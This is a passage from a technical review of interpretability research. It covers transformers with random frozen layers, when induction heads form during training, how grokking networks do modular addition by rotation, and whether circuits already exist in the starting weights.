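- *Needle in a haystack*, in which the model reads up to 30 pairs of markers and values, then one marker again, and must give its value. After "a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4 b", the answer is 2.
- *Decimal addition* of two ten-digit numbers, with the digits in reverse order.
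- *Parenthesis balancing*, in which the model must tell whether a row of up to 60 parentheses is properly nested.

The following table gives the median test accuracy over ten random starts, in percent.

| Task | Random layers, width 1024 | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1024 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100.0 | 1.3 | 100.0 | 97.2 |
| Needle in a haystack | 100.0 | 7.5 | 100.0 | 12.0 |
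| Decimal addition | 100.0 | 26.6 | 100.0 | 67.5 |
| Parenthesis balancing | 100.0 | 87.3 | 92.3 | 100.0 |

The fully trained model's score of 92.3 percent on parentheses probably reflects poor training settings. A fully trained LSTM, an older type of network that processes its input one token at a time, scored only 53.0 percent on decimal addition. In modular addition, the trained parts of the random transformer had about 204,000 weights and the frozen layers had about 25 million.

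Inside the haystack model, Zhong and Andreas found attention patterns like those of an induction circuit. A head in the first layer attended from each value to the marker before it, and a head in the second attended from the final marker to the matching value. Random weights can do this because a head's attention score is xᵢᵀMxⱼ, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the vectors at two positions and M is, in this model, a fixed random matrix. Training can't change M, but it can adjust the position vectors so that the score is high whenever position j comes just before position i. The model had 100 position vectors of 1,024 numbers each, so there were over 100,000 adjustable numbers for about 5,000 such scores. With that many, training could produce a previous-token head from almost any large random matrix, so M needn't have resembled such a head beforehand.

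The modular addition model raises the same issue, because its circular structure was in the embeddings, the part that Zhong and Andreas had trained. The embeddings placed the numbers 0 to 198 around a circle, as those of fully trained models also do, and two further measurements suggested that the model added numbers by adding angles, like the hands of a clock.

They call this *subspace selection*. The activations at each position are a point in a space of 1,024 dimensions. If the embeddings keep these points within a flat slice of only a few dimensions, the random layers act on that slice like a much smaller network. Each slice gives a different small network, and training the embeddings finds a slice on which the random layers happen to compute the right thing. In the modular addition model, ten directions accounted for 63.6 percent of the variation in activity after the first layer, while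 the ten most variable neurons accounted for only 3.3 percent. The computation was therefore spread across many neurons, unlike in the sparse subnetworks that pruning produces. The pattern was weaker in the haystack model, where ten directions accounted for only 30.0 percent.

To test how complex a computation can fit in such a slice, Zhong and Andreas generated random three-layer transformers of various widths as targets, then trained only the embeddings of another random transformer to imitate them. The error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 16 to 32, and training all the weights worked much better. If the tasks in the table need only a few dimensions, this would explain why a model 1,024 wide could solve them all. Zhong and Andreas show how to construct a solution to each task with a width that does not grow with the length of the input.

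Models with random layers did much worse than fully trained ones when there was no compact rule to find. Zhong and Andreas assigned a random value to each of 262,144 pairs of numbers and had models of width 128 memorize them. The fully trained model learned 80.5 percent of the values, and the model with random layers learned 4.5 percent. The model with random layers had fewer trainable weights, but it also stored only 0.41 bits in each, compared with 2.88 for the fully trained model. On simple children's stories, a model with random layers and a width of 512 wrote text that was largely grammatical but made no sense. Its loss was about the same as a fully trained model's at width 32.

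These failures are evidence against the strongest form of Wentworth's objection. If an embedding could turn a random transformer into anything, as a mask can in his example, memorization would not have been so hard. The random layers evidently make some computations easier to produce than others. This ability seems to come from the transformer's design and width rather than a lucky draw of weights, because the networks solved the four tasks consistently from one random start to the next.

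### Writing the function into the prompt

In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) left even the embedding and unembedding random. They used a single attention layer and preceded each input with a *soft prompt*, a list of vectors that need not correspond to words. They proved that for almost every random draw of the weights, and for any function in a broad class of continuous functions, some soft prompt makes the network approximate that function to any desired accuracy.

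The proof uses a standard way of estimating a function f from n known points xᵢ with values yᵢ. The estimate at a new point x is an average of the known values that gives more weight to nearby points:

f(x) ≈ Σᵢ yᵢ · exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²) / Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²)

Here h sets how quickly a point's influence fades with distance. Attention computes an average of the same form, where each prompt vector contributes a value weighted by exp(score). The squared distance expands into ‖x‖² plus terms that are at most linear in x, and ‖x‖² cancels because it is the same for every i. Matching the attention scores to the remaining terms therefore means solving linear equations for each prompt vector, and random weights almost always allow a solution. A further adjustment suppresses the input's attention to itself.

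This is a striking demonstration of what a prompt can do, but weak evidence for latent circuits. The prompt has one vector for each known point, which encodes both the point and its value. Hsu and Lai solve for a new prompt whenever the function or the random weights change. The untrained network supplies a weighted average, which is built into attention, and the prompt contains everything specific to the function.

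### Which of the four claims gain support

All of these methods show that computations can be extracted from untrained networks. Masks and prompts work so generally that their success is little evidence about any particular circuit. Training embeddings is more informative because it sometimes fails.

None of them shows a complex circuit working at initialization. Zhong and Andreas came closest to testing this directly when they also froze the embedding and trained just the unembedding, which can only combine the activity of existing neurons. Accuracy was 0.4 percent on the modular addition test pairs, which is about chance, and 17.7 percent on the haystack task, where always naming the most frequent value in the row would get roughly 17 percent. The haystack model had something like an induction circuit when its embeddings were trained, but its output showed no sign of one when they weren't.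 For simple visual features, however, Zhong and Andreas cite a 2009 study by Jarrett and colleagues in which linear combinations of random image filters did about as well as fully trained networks on some vision tasks. This fits the exception Wentworth makes for edge detectors.

Results on parenthesis balancing give some support to the claim that a partial signal exists at initialization. Training only the unembedding reached 92.3 percent accuracy on this task, probably in part because an untrained head attends almost evenly, so its output reflects the proportion of opening to closing parentheses. Any sequence with unequal numbers of the two is unbalanced, which provides a shortcut that the haystack task lacks.

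These experiments leave the tangent-space claim mostly untested, because they change the network too much. If all the weights in a layer have the same magnitude, deleting 70 percent of them moves the layer by 84 percent of its original distance from zero, so there is no reason to expect an approximation for small changes to hold. Training the unembedding does stay within the tangent space, because the token scores are linear in the unembedding's weights, but it explores only a small part of that space.

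The models of width 16 suggest that ordinary training does not need to use any of these extractable computations. Such a model reached 1.3 percent on modular addition with random middle layers and 97.2 percent with full training. Embedding training may have missed a code that would have worked, but the more natural explanation is that full training built something the narrow random layers could not provide.

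The random layers are good enough at width 1024, so ordinary training could still use them. Zhong and Andreas leave open whether the mechanisms they found gradually develop into those of fully trained models or full training takes another path. Their measurements of activity suggest there may be differences. After the first layer of the haystack model, ten directions accounted for 83.5 percent of the variation with full training, compared with 30.0 percent with random layers. In modular addition the order was reversed, with 21.5 percent for full training and 63.6 percent for random layers. A more direct test would be to train a whole transformer, then restore the original random weights in its middle layers while keeping the trained embedding and unembedding. If the model still did the task, training would have relied on what the random layers could already do. A failure would be harder to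 interpret, because the embeddings could have come to depend on even slight changes that training made to the middle layers.

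## Checkpoint studies of language models

Checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, show when a circuit becomes measurable, which attention heads it uses and whether those heads change over training. Many checkpoint studies follow the induction circuit because a simple test can detect it in models of very different sizes.

### How to recognize an induction head

The test uses random tokens. A researcher draws 50 of them, repeats them in the same order, and gives the model the whole row of 100. Knowledge of ordinary language doesn't help with the second half, but anyone who remembers the first half can predict it. Suppose the row begins "lamp seven wet fork". When "lamp" comes round again at position 51, an induction head should attend to "seven", the token that followed "lamp" the first time. The prefix-matching score is the average share of attention that a head gives to the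 correct position:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ α(i, i − n + 1), for i from n + 1 to 2n

n is the length of the random stretch, and α(i, j) is the share of attention the head gives to position j from position i. A perfect induction head scores 1. A head that attends evenly to all positions so far, as most untrained heads roughly do, scores about 0.014.

This score measures only where a head attends. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* also requires an induction head to copy, which means raising the probability of the token it attends to. Aoyama and colleagues also test how often the whole model's top prediction is the correct token. In a sample run, this accuracy rose slightly later than the scores of individual heads. Part of the delay comes from the measure itself, because accuracy does not change when the correct token climbs from last place among 50,257 to second place.

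### The window in which the heads form

In 2022 researchers at the AI company Anthropic applied such tests to 34 transformers over the course of training. The smallest had one layer, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion weights. They also measured in-context learning, the benefit a model gets from earlier text, by comparing its loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. Early in training the difference was less than 0.15 nats (units of loss based on the natural logarithm). It then rose to about 0.4 nats and stayed there, which means that the model typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

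The rise happened between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, which was 1 or 2 percent of the way through for the large models. For the small models, the paper also gives a range of 1 to 3 billion. Prefix-matching scores jumped in the same window, and the loss curve had a small bump, the only place where its slope did not steadily flatten. One-layer models, which cannot form the circuit, showed none of these changes.

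An induction circuit would explain how the models' predictions changed. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, one model became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which appears several times. It became worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". In small models made only of attention layers, deleting the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning, from the start of that training window until the end of training.

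The evidence for an abrupt change is much better in the small models than in the large ones. The researchers saved the small models about every 50 million tokens, so around 50 checkpoints fall within the window. They saved each large model only 14 or 15 times, each time after about twice as many steps as the time before. In four of the six large models, the checkpoints nearest the window are at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one lies inside it. The researchers also trained each model only once, and all the models that shared a dataset read the same text in the same order. This could have made the timing of the change look more uniform, although small models trained on a different dataset of books went through the same change.

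A model's behaviour can change sharply without a sharp change in each head. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a controlled experiment by Singh and colleagues (2024) in which many heads gradually became induction heads. The heads' contributions were largely additive, and the abrupt improvement came from their sum.

### What determines the timing

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined three public models. Pythia and OLMo are ordinary transformers with about 1 billion weights each, and OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion weights for each token. Xu took ten checkpoints each of Pythia and OLMo and eight of OLMoE, and measured each head's *selectivity*, which is its attention to the correct position divided by its average attention to other positions. Xu counted a head as an induction head only if its selectivity was at least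 50.

The table shows how many tokens each model had been trained on at the first checkpoint where it passed a milestone. An attention sink is a head that puts a large share of its attention on the first token, whatever the text.

| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest checkpoint examined | 2 million | 2 billion | 20 billion |
| 3 induction heads | 6 billion | 23 billion | 20 billion |
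| 30 heads attending to the current token | 6 billion | 52 billion | 20 billion |
| 30 previous-token heads | 6 billion | 117 billion | 20 billion |
| Half of all heads are attention sinks | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |
| End of training | 300 billion | 3,048 billion | 5,117 billion |

In all three models, induction heads appeared long before attention sinks made up half of the heads. The table doesn't show which part of the induction circuit came first, because the previous-token milestone counts 30 heads and a circuit needs only one. OLMo may therefore have had a previous-token head before its induction heads, though the table seems to show the opposite order.

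These figures are also upper limits, because a head could have formed at any time since the previous checkpoint. OLMoE's 20 billion is the earliest checkpoint available. Xu's main series for Pythia has no checkpoints between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, but a separate check of how noisy the scores were included one at 2.1 billion, where the best head already had a selectivity of 125. Pythia's first strong induction head therefore formed well before the 6 billion tokens in the table.

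Aoyama and colleagues can predict the timing from two training settings. Let B be the number of sequences in each batch and C the number of tokens in each sequence. They define emergence as the point where the best prefix-matching score leaves its initial plateau, and the number of tokens the model has read by then is about

N = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38.

They fitted this formula to 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, and its predictions correlated with the observed values at 0.986. For Pythia's settings, B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens. This agrees with Xu's measurements of Pythia's strongest induction head, whose selectivity rose from 0.2 at 0.5 billion tokens to 3.9 at 1.1 billion. Pythia models were among the 35, so the agreement is not an independent test.

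The formula is less accurate for Anthropic's small models. They were trained on about a million tokens per step, in sequences of 8,192 tokens. For these settings, the formula predicts that induction heads form after about 0.4 billion tokens, well before the observed window. The sequences are four times longer than any used to fit the formula, and Aoyama and colleagues suspect that very long sequences delay induction heads by making the right position harder to find. Anthropic's researchers also increased the learning rate gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which may have slowed the early stages of training.

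The training text determines whether the heads form. Aoyama and colleagues controlled two repetition rates in their artificial text, *frequency* and *reliability*. In "red cup blue jug red cup blue hat", three of the eight tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 3/8. Two of those three repeats, "red" and "cup", are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 2/3.

Researchers trained 60 small models on data that used word-pair statistics from real web pages, varying the frequency of repeated tokens and the reliability with which the same token followed each repeat. With a reliability of 0.1, induction heads never formed, even when 90 percent of tokens were repeats. With a frequency of 0.1, they formed whenever the reliability was 0.3 or more. Induction heads therefore depended more on how reliable the repeats were than on how many there were. This makes sense if the gradient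 drives the process, since copying the token that came next last time lowers the loss only when it is usually right.

A related experiment used real text but varied the share of passages that contained a repeated pair of tokens. When the share was 30 percent, no induction heads formed. Above that, a larger share produced stronger heads but had no significant effect on when they emerged.

### Heads that join and leave the circuit

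The heads that perform induction when the circuit forms are often not the ones that perform it at the end of training. Xu tested every head at every checkpoint and compared the first set of induction heads with the last. The overlap (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo, and 0.29 for OLMoE. It stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 for selectivity thresholds from 30 to 100.

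The selectivity of OLMoE's two strongest induction heads at 20 billion tokens fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1 by the end of training. In Pythia, one of the two leading heads fell from 164 to about the threshold of 50, and a head that had not been an induction head when the circuit formed reached 113. OLMo gained induction heads and lost none.

Xu then deleted groups of heads to see whether they still mattered. In Pythia, deleting the three declining heads when the circuit formed reduced accuracy on the random-token test by 10.2 percentage points. Deleting them at the end of training, when they had become attention sinks, made no real difference.

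In OLMoE, deleting the declining heads still lowered accuracy by 4.0 points at the end of training, when the whole model was right only about 4 or 5 percent of the time. By then, the two strongest of these heads attended to the earlier copy of the current token instead of the token after it. One had an induction selectivity of only 1, yet deleting it alone lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Xu attributes this to the heads having moved to a different step of the same computation. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reports evidence of a mechanism in GPT-2 that would fit this explanation, in which one head finds the earlier copy and passes on its position, and a later head attends to the token after it. A score based on attention to that next token would be low for the first head even if the circuit depended heavily on it.

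Xu had only one training run of each model, so what happened to any particular head may be due to chance. But the general pattern has some support elsewhere. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites Yin and Steinhardt (2025), who found that some induction heads later became function-vector heads, which contribute most to a model's ability to learn a task from a few examples in its prompt.

### Were particular heads destined for the role?

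Turnover among induction heads counts against a simple version of the "already there" view, in which a trained model's induction heads are the ones whose starting weights happened to suit them best. Even if favourable starting weights explain why one head in Pythia became an induction head late in training, they did not make it one when the circuit first formed. Turnover also makes it harder to work backwards from a finished model, because a search for the circuit's origins in the starting weights of the final induction heads would include heads that played no part in forming the circuit and miss others that did.

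Pythia's strongest induction head clearly wasn't doing induction at initialization. It is a good test case if the claim is restricted to the heads that form the circuit, because it was the strongest both at formation, with a selectivity of 172, and at the end, with 182. Xu's measurements of this head begin almost at initialization. Its selectivity was 1.0 at each of the first four checkpoints, up to 0.13 billion tokens, so it attended to the correct position no more than to any other. At 0.5 billion tokens its selectivity was 0.2, so the correct position got only a fifth of the average attention.

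A partial signal is harder to exclude. The score depends on both heads of the circuit, so a seed like the one in the two-number model, with each part at 1 percent of full strength, would add only one ten-thousandth of the final selectivity. For this head that is about 0.02, too small to show in Xu's figures, which are rounded to one decimal place. The starting weights might therefore have favoured this head without visibly affecting its score.

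The timing suggests that such seeds, if they exist, are not rare. When Aoyama and colleagues compared training runs with three random seeds, the standard deviation of the step at which the circuit emerged was only about 2 to 16 percent, depending on the training settings, so there is no sign that its formation depended on an unusually lucky head. Chance may affect which heads form the circuit, but it seems to have little effect on whether or when it forms.

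Induction heads also depend on the training data, which further weakens the idea that they are predetermined. A network trained on text with few reliable repetitions forms no induction heads, whatever its starting weights, and the head that might have become one presumably does something else. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes heads as interchangeable before training, with small differences growing during training until each head has its own function. On this account, the starting weights can influence the outcome, but the difference that gives one head an advantage need not resemble induction.

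### Grammar in BERT

Attention heads in other kinds of model also specialize within short periods. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) describes training three copies of BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. In trained BERT models, some heads attend to grammatical partners. For example, one head may link a verb to its object, and another may link a noun to its adjective.

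They measured this structure by treating the attention of the best heads as a diagram of the sentence and counting how often it linked a word to its correct partner. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs where only one sentence in each pair is acceptable. The model is right if it scores the acceptable sentence higher.

In all three runs, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. At the start of the drop, the attention structure appeared suddenly and then levelled off. The loss kept falling, and the BLiMP score improved sharply only after that. The onset of each change was defined as the point where the curve bends most, found by comparing the slope just before with the slope just after. Every curve has such a point, so this method can date an abrupt change but can't prove that one occurred. The shape of the curves is better evidence, and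 it remained when continuous measures replaced all-or-nothing accuracy.

This is a plausible example, from real language, of the evolutionary explanation, in which one part of a mechanism is useful before the rest exists. The loss fell as soon as the attention structure appeared, and the ability to judge difficult sentences came later. Timing alone doesn't prove that the structure caused the drop in loss, since something else could have developed in the same period. Chen and colleagues also found no correlation among finished models between the strength of this structure and the model's abilities. Experiments that suppress the structure during training give better evidence that grammatical ability depends on it.

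### Finding changes without choosing a circuit first

To use any of these scores, a researcher must know what kind of head to look for. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead tracks the *local learning coefficient*, which measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights. The coefficient is low when many small changes to the weights leave the loss nearly the same.

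The local learning coefficient, λ, is defined for a set of weights at a low point of the loss. Around that point is a region where the loss is higher by at most ε, and as ε shrinks, the region's volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ. In a network with only two weights, a and b, if the loss is a² + b², the region is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the loss is a² and b has no effect, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. In a real network, an algorithm estimates λ by making many small random changes to the weights near a checkpoint and recording how much the loss tends to rise. The definition strictly applies only at a low point, which a network in the middle of training has not reached, but Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training.

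Hoogland et al. (2024) trained a language model with two attention layers and 3 million weights. They divided its training into five stages at the points where the local learning coefficient, a measure of model complexity based on the shape of the loss around the current weights, briefly levelled off. In the first stage, the model learned which token tends to follow which. In the second, it began to use the order of tokens and learned common longer phrases. Previous-token heads appeared in the third stage, and induction heads appeared in the fourth, along with better in-context learning. Other training runs gave similar divisions. The method found the boundaries without any information about heads, but the researchers matched them to known changes afterwards. A circuit that was present but had no effect on the loss would not affect the coefficient either, so the stages show when circuits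 begin to affect the loss, which may be later than when their components first exist.

Previous-token heads are useful in ordinary text apart from their role in induction, so their earlier appearance fits the evolutionary explanation. But the scores would probably show this order even if that explanation were wrong, because an induction head of this type cannot score well on prefix matching until a previous-token head supplies the information it needs, even if the rest of the induction head is already well developed.

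Measuring the weights directly can reveal a circuit forming before the usual test does. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) reviews an earlier study of the same small model that measured how strongly the induction heads read what the previous-token heads write. This connection grew gradually from about step 2,000 of 50,000 and faster from about step 8,500. Prefix-matching scores, the usual test, changed mostly after that, in the stage that ended at step 17,500, so the two parts had been connecting for thousands of steps before the test gave a clear result. The two-number model predicts this sort of mutual growth, but the measurements don't show whether the connection grew from a useful ingredient in the starting weights.

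Wang and colleagues developed another measure, *susceptibility*, which relates individual heads to individual predictions. They make small random changes to one head's weights and check whether the changes that raise the model's overall loss also make a particular token less likely. If they do, the head probably supports that prediction, and if they make the token more likely, the head probably works against it. The model has 16 heads, so each token in its context gets 16 numbers. A program then plots the tokens in two dimensions, placing those with similar numbers close together.

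At step 900, the map barely separated different kinds of token. By step 17,500, tokens that completed a repeated pair had moved to one side. The underlying numbers for these tokens stayed small until about step 2,000, then rose, slowly at first and rapidly just before step 10,000. This roughly matches the growth of the connection between the heads.

The map also showed a separate cluster that nobody had been looking for. It contained spaces that followed other spaces, arranged by how many came before them. The model had apparently learned to count spaces. The computation seems to involve many heads, so it would be difficult to say which were destined for a task like this.

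Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with three more training runs of the same small model. Different heads became induction heads in different runs, but the maps had very similar layouts and developed in similar ways. The overall organization therefore seems to come mostly from the model's design and the training data. The choice of heads seems to depend on something that varied between runs. This could be the starting weights or the order of the training examples, since the researchers changed both.

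## Checkpoint studies of modular addition

The scores used to track induction heads through training capture only part of the circuit. Researchers know the finished algorithm for modular addition in much more detail, so they can measure the whole computation at every checkpoint. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* describes this algorithm in a one-layer transformer and uses it to divide training into three phases.

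The network adds two numbers modulo p = 113. It reads the two numbers followed by an equals sign, represents each number as a vector of width 128, and has four attention heads and 512 neurons. Nanda and his colleagues trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Training lasted 40,000 epochs, or full passes through the training data, with one step per epoch. At every step, weight decay shrank all the weights slightly, so a weight could stay large only if the gradient kept restoring it. The network soon fit its training pairs, but test accuracy came close to 100 percent only after about 10,000 epochs.

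### Addition by rotation

The network treats numbers as angles. For a frequency k, it represents the number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p. As a runs from 0 to p − 1, the angle goes around the circle k times. A full turn leads back to the starting point, which is how the remainder comes out without any division. The calculation has three steps:

1. The embedding turns a and b into cosines and sines at a few frequencies.
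2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these values to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For each possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc), and adds up the results for all the frequencies. Each cosine has its maximum, 1, when c is the right answer.

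On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. At frequency 1, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees (cosine 0, sine −1) and 5 is at 150 degrees (cosine −0.87, sine 0.5). The formulas in step 2 give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87 for the sum, which correspond to 60 degrees, the position of 2. In step 3 the answer 2 scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, so a small error could change the answer. A second frequency, with 150 degrees per hour, gives those neighbours much lower scores.

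| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 11 or 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 or 6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 9 or 7 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now leads by 1 instead of 0.13. The same happens with p = 113, where frequency 14 gives a score of 0.998 to an answer that is wrong by 8, but frequency 35 gives that answer −0.990.

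Step 2 is the hard part for a network because most of its operations only add weighted inputs. An attention head can multiply, since it scales the information it copies by its attention weight, and both can depend on the input numbers. Two heads in this network multiply this way, each mainly at one frequency, and the other two mostly amplify the embedding. The neurons do the rest of the multiplication.

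### Evidence that the network works this way

Nanda and his colleagues first looked for waves in the weights. There are 56 distinct frequencies, because k and 113 − k give the same wave. The embedding had appreciable strength at only six of them, and the later layers used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with a single frequency accounted for more than 85 percent of the variation in activity. They then measured the neurons' activity along the directions that the output layer uses. Multiples of cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), which step 2 requires, accounted for 93 to 98 percent of the variation.

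Weights can be periodic without producing the network's answers, so the researchers also deleted parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs made the loss much worse, while removing everything else reduced it by 70 percent. When they removed the ten directions that the output layer uses, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by treating all answers as equally likely. Finally, they replaced the outputs with a weighted sum of five cosines. The sum left 5 percent of the variation in the outputs unexplained, but that remainder was evidently not helping, because the replacement lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

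Later work has confirmed that networks use waves but found that they combine them in different ways. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains a distinction that Zhong and colleagues drew in 2023. A "clock" network adds the two angles, as above, whereas a "pizza" network adds the two points on the circle as vectors, which needs no multiplication at that stage. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and only the right answer is in every set. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a similar account works for modular multiplication.

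*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) looks for the same computation in networks trained with other learning rules. To recover 95 percent of their test accuracy, networks trained with ordinary gradients needed their 6.7 strongest frequencies on average, while those trained with a rule called DFC needed 9.3. The learning rule therefore affects how widely the computation spreads over frequencies. Networks reach wave-based solutions under so many conditions that a rare set of starting weights can't be necessary.

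### Measuring the circuit before it shows

With the finished algorithm in hand, Nanda and colleagues could go back to earlier checkpoints and ask how much of it was in place. For every pair of inputs the network produces a score for each possible answer, and a Fourier transform rewrites these scores as a sum of waves in a and b. They defined two progress measures:

- *Restricted loss* is the loss after deleting every wave except a constant and those that depend on a + b at the five key frequencies. It is low if the circuit can do the task without help from the rest of the network.
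- *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only those key waves. Memorized answers should be spread over all frequencies and survive this deletion, so a high excluded loss suggests that the network relies on the circuit even for pairs it has memorized.

The two measures moved long before the network could answer new pairs.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
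|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | high and flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

For about 8,000 epochs, the circuit grew while test loss hardly moved. Training loss was also flat, so the network was replacing one way of answering the training pairs with another. On new pairs, the memorized part still added wrong signals that outweighed the circuit's. When the researchers deleted everything but the key frequencies, accuracy improved earlier than in the intact network. Four more runs with different random seeds went through the same phases. All finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

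Weight decay seems to drive the shift from memorizing to generalizing. The sum of the squared weights fell during circuit formation and more sharply during cleanup, as expected if the circuit can produce the same answers with smaller weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* credits Varma and colleagues (2023) with a fuller version of this explanation, in which memorizing and generalizing circuits compete and weight decay favours the more efficient one. In a run without weight decay, Nanda and his colleagues saw no rise in excluded loss, so the circuit apparently never formed.

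*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) points out that in studies of modular addition, the last layer typically looks organized before the embedding has settled. The two layers could still be strengthening each other, since a partly ordered embedding may be enough to give the last layer a useful gradient.

### Why steady growth counts against a random walk

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, suggested in 2022 that grokking might be a random walk. Once a network has memorized its training pairs, many settings of its weights fit them equally well. Noise could move the network among these settings until it reached one that also worked on new pairs. If so, the circuit should be absent until shortly before test accuracy rises, but both progress measures changed over thousands of epochs.

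This argument is open to objection because the researchers chose the five frequencies after seeing where training ended. In hindsight, even a random walk appears to make steady progress toward its endpoint. After half its steps, it has moved, on average, halfway along the straight line from its start to its endpoint.

Several details make the objection unconvincing here. One variant of excluded loss doesn't require knowing which frequencies the trained network uses. The researchers computed the loss separately for all 56 frequencies and took the highest value, and the curves looked broadly similar. Excluded loss also measures what the network relies on to answer, and there is no reason to expect drift among equally good settings to make it rely more and more on a few waves. Finally, every training step used the full set of training pairs, so the choice of batches added no noise that could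 drive a random walk.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, trained two-layer networks on 80 percent of the pairs, with a tenth of the training labels replaced at random. They measured how strongly a single frequency, whichever it was, dominated each neuron's weights. Over 2,000 epochs, weight decay shrank most neurons almost to nothing, but a few grew, and those had weights concentrated on a single frequency. The correctly labeled examples drove most of their growth and the randomly labeled ones almost none, a difference that noise would not produce. They also derive the waves from the statistics of the training data instead of assuming them.

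The circuit's steady growth doesn't show what it grew from. During memorization, the excluded loss fell along with the training loss, so the key frequencies were not yet contributing noticeably to the answers. But each answer depends on a product of at least three waves (one for a, one for b and one in the output layer), so weak waves would be even harder to detect than in the two-number model. The later curves could look the same whether those waves came from the starting weights or formed during the first few hundred epochs.

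Weight decay rules out a circuit that survived from the starting weights without support from training. With the settings used here, it multiplies every weight by 0.999 at each step. Without support from the gradient, a starting weight would shrink to a quarter of its size by epoch 1,400 and to less than one ten-thousandth by epoch 9,400. Anything from the starting weights that lasted until cleanup must have been useful enough for training to maintain it.

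### Is there already a circle at initialization?

The frequencies differ from run to run. Nanda and colleagues found 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 in their main run, and the following in the other four:

- 2, 9, 19 and 31
- 40, 44 and 53
- 31, 45, 49 and 52
- 17, 32, 42 and 51

Three frequencies occur in two runs each, which is about as many repeats as random picks would produce. The task doesn't favour any frequency, because 113 is prime and renumbering the inputs can therefore turn any frequency into any other without changing the addition table. The choice must come from the starting weights or from which pairs were in the training set, since nothing else in these runs was random. The starting weights may well influence which version of the circuit forms, but that doesn't mean they already contain the circuit.

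A plot by the AI researcher Eric Michaud seems to show that a network's initial weights not only influence the structure it learns but already contain part of it. In *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, including Michaud, used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a cloud of points is most spread out. When they plotted a trained transformer's embedding along its two main directions, the numbers formed a circle. The untrained embedding showed no such structure along its own main directions. But when they plotted the untrained embedding along the trained one's main directions, much of the circle was already visible.

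They concluded that the structure "already existed (partially) at initialization" and that training mostly pruned the other dimensions. In their version of the lottery ticket hypothesis, the winning tickets are directions in the embedding instead of subnetworks. Nanda has called the picture his favourite piece of evidence for the lottery ticket explanation over the random walk explanation.

A circle on well-chosen axes proves little by itself. In Nanda's network, the embedding starts as 113 random points in a space of 128 dimensions. There are always two axes along which such points form a perfect circle, in any chosen order, because each axis has 128 adjustable numbers and must satisfy only 113 equations. Michaud did not search for axes that made the starting points look circular, which makes the picture stronger evidence. But training began from those points, so the final axes may reflect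 their accidental features.

A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that training settles on a frequency for reasons unrelated to the starting embedding, then strengthens whatever trace of that wave the embedding happens to contain. Let E₀ be the starting embedding, with p rows and d columns of independent random numbers of typical size σ, and let the column vector c list the wave's values for the p inputs. The trace of the wave is the direction g = E₀ᵀc, and amplifying it makes g one of the main directions of the final embedding. The sine wave supplies the other. Seen along these two directions, the starting points lie around a circle of radius

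r = σ√(2d/p),

with each point displaced at random by about σ along either axis. For d = 128 and p = 113 the radius is 1.5σ, a blurry ring. With d = 256 it is 2.1σ, and with a smaller p it would be clearer still.

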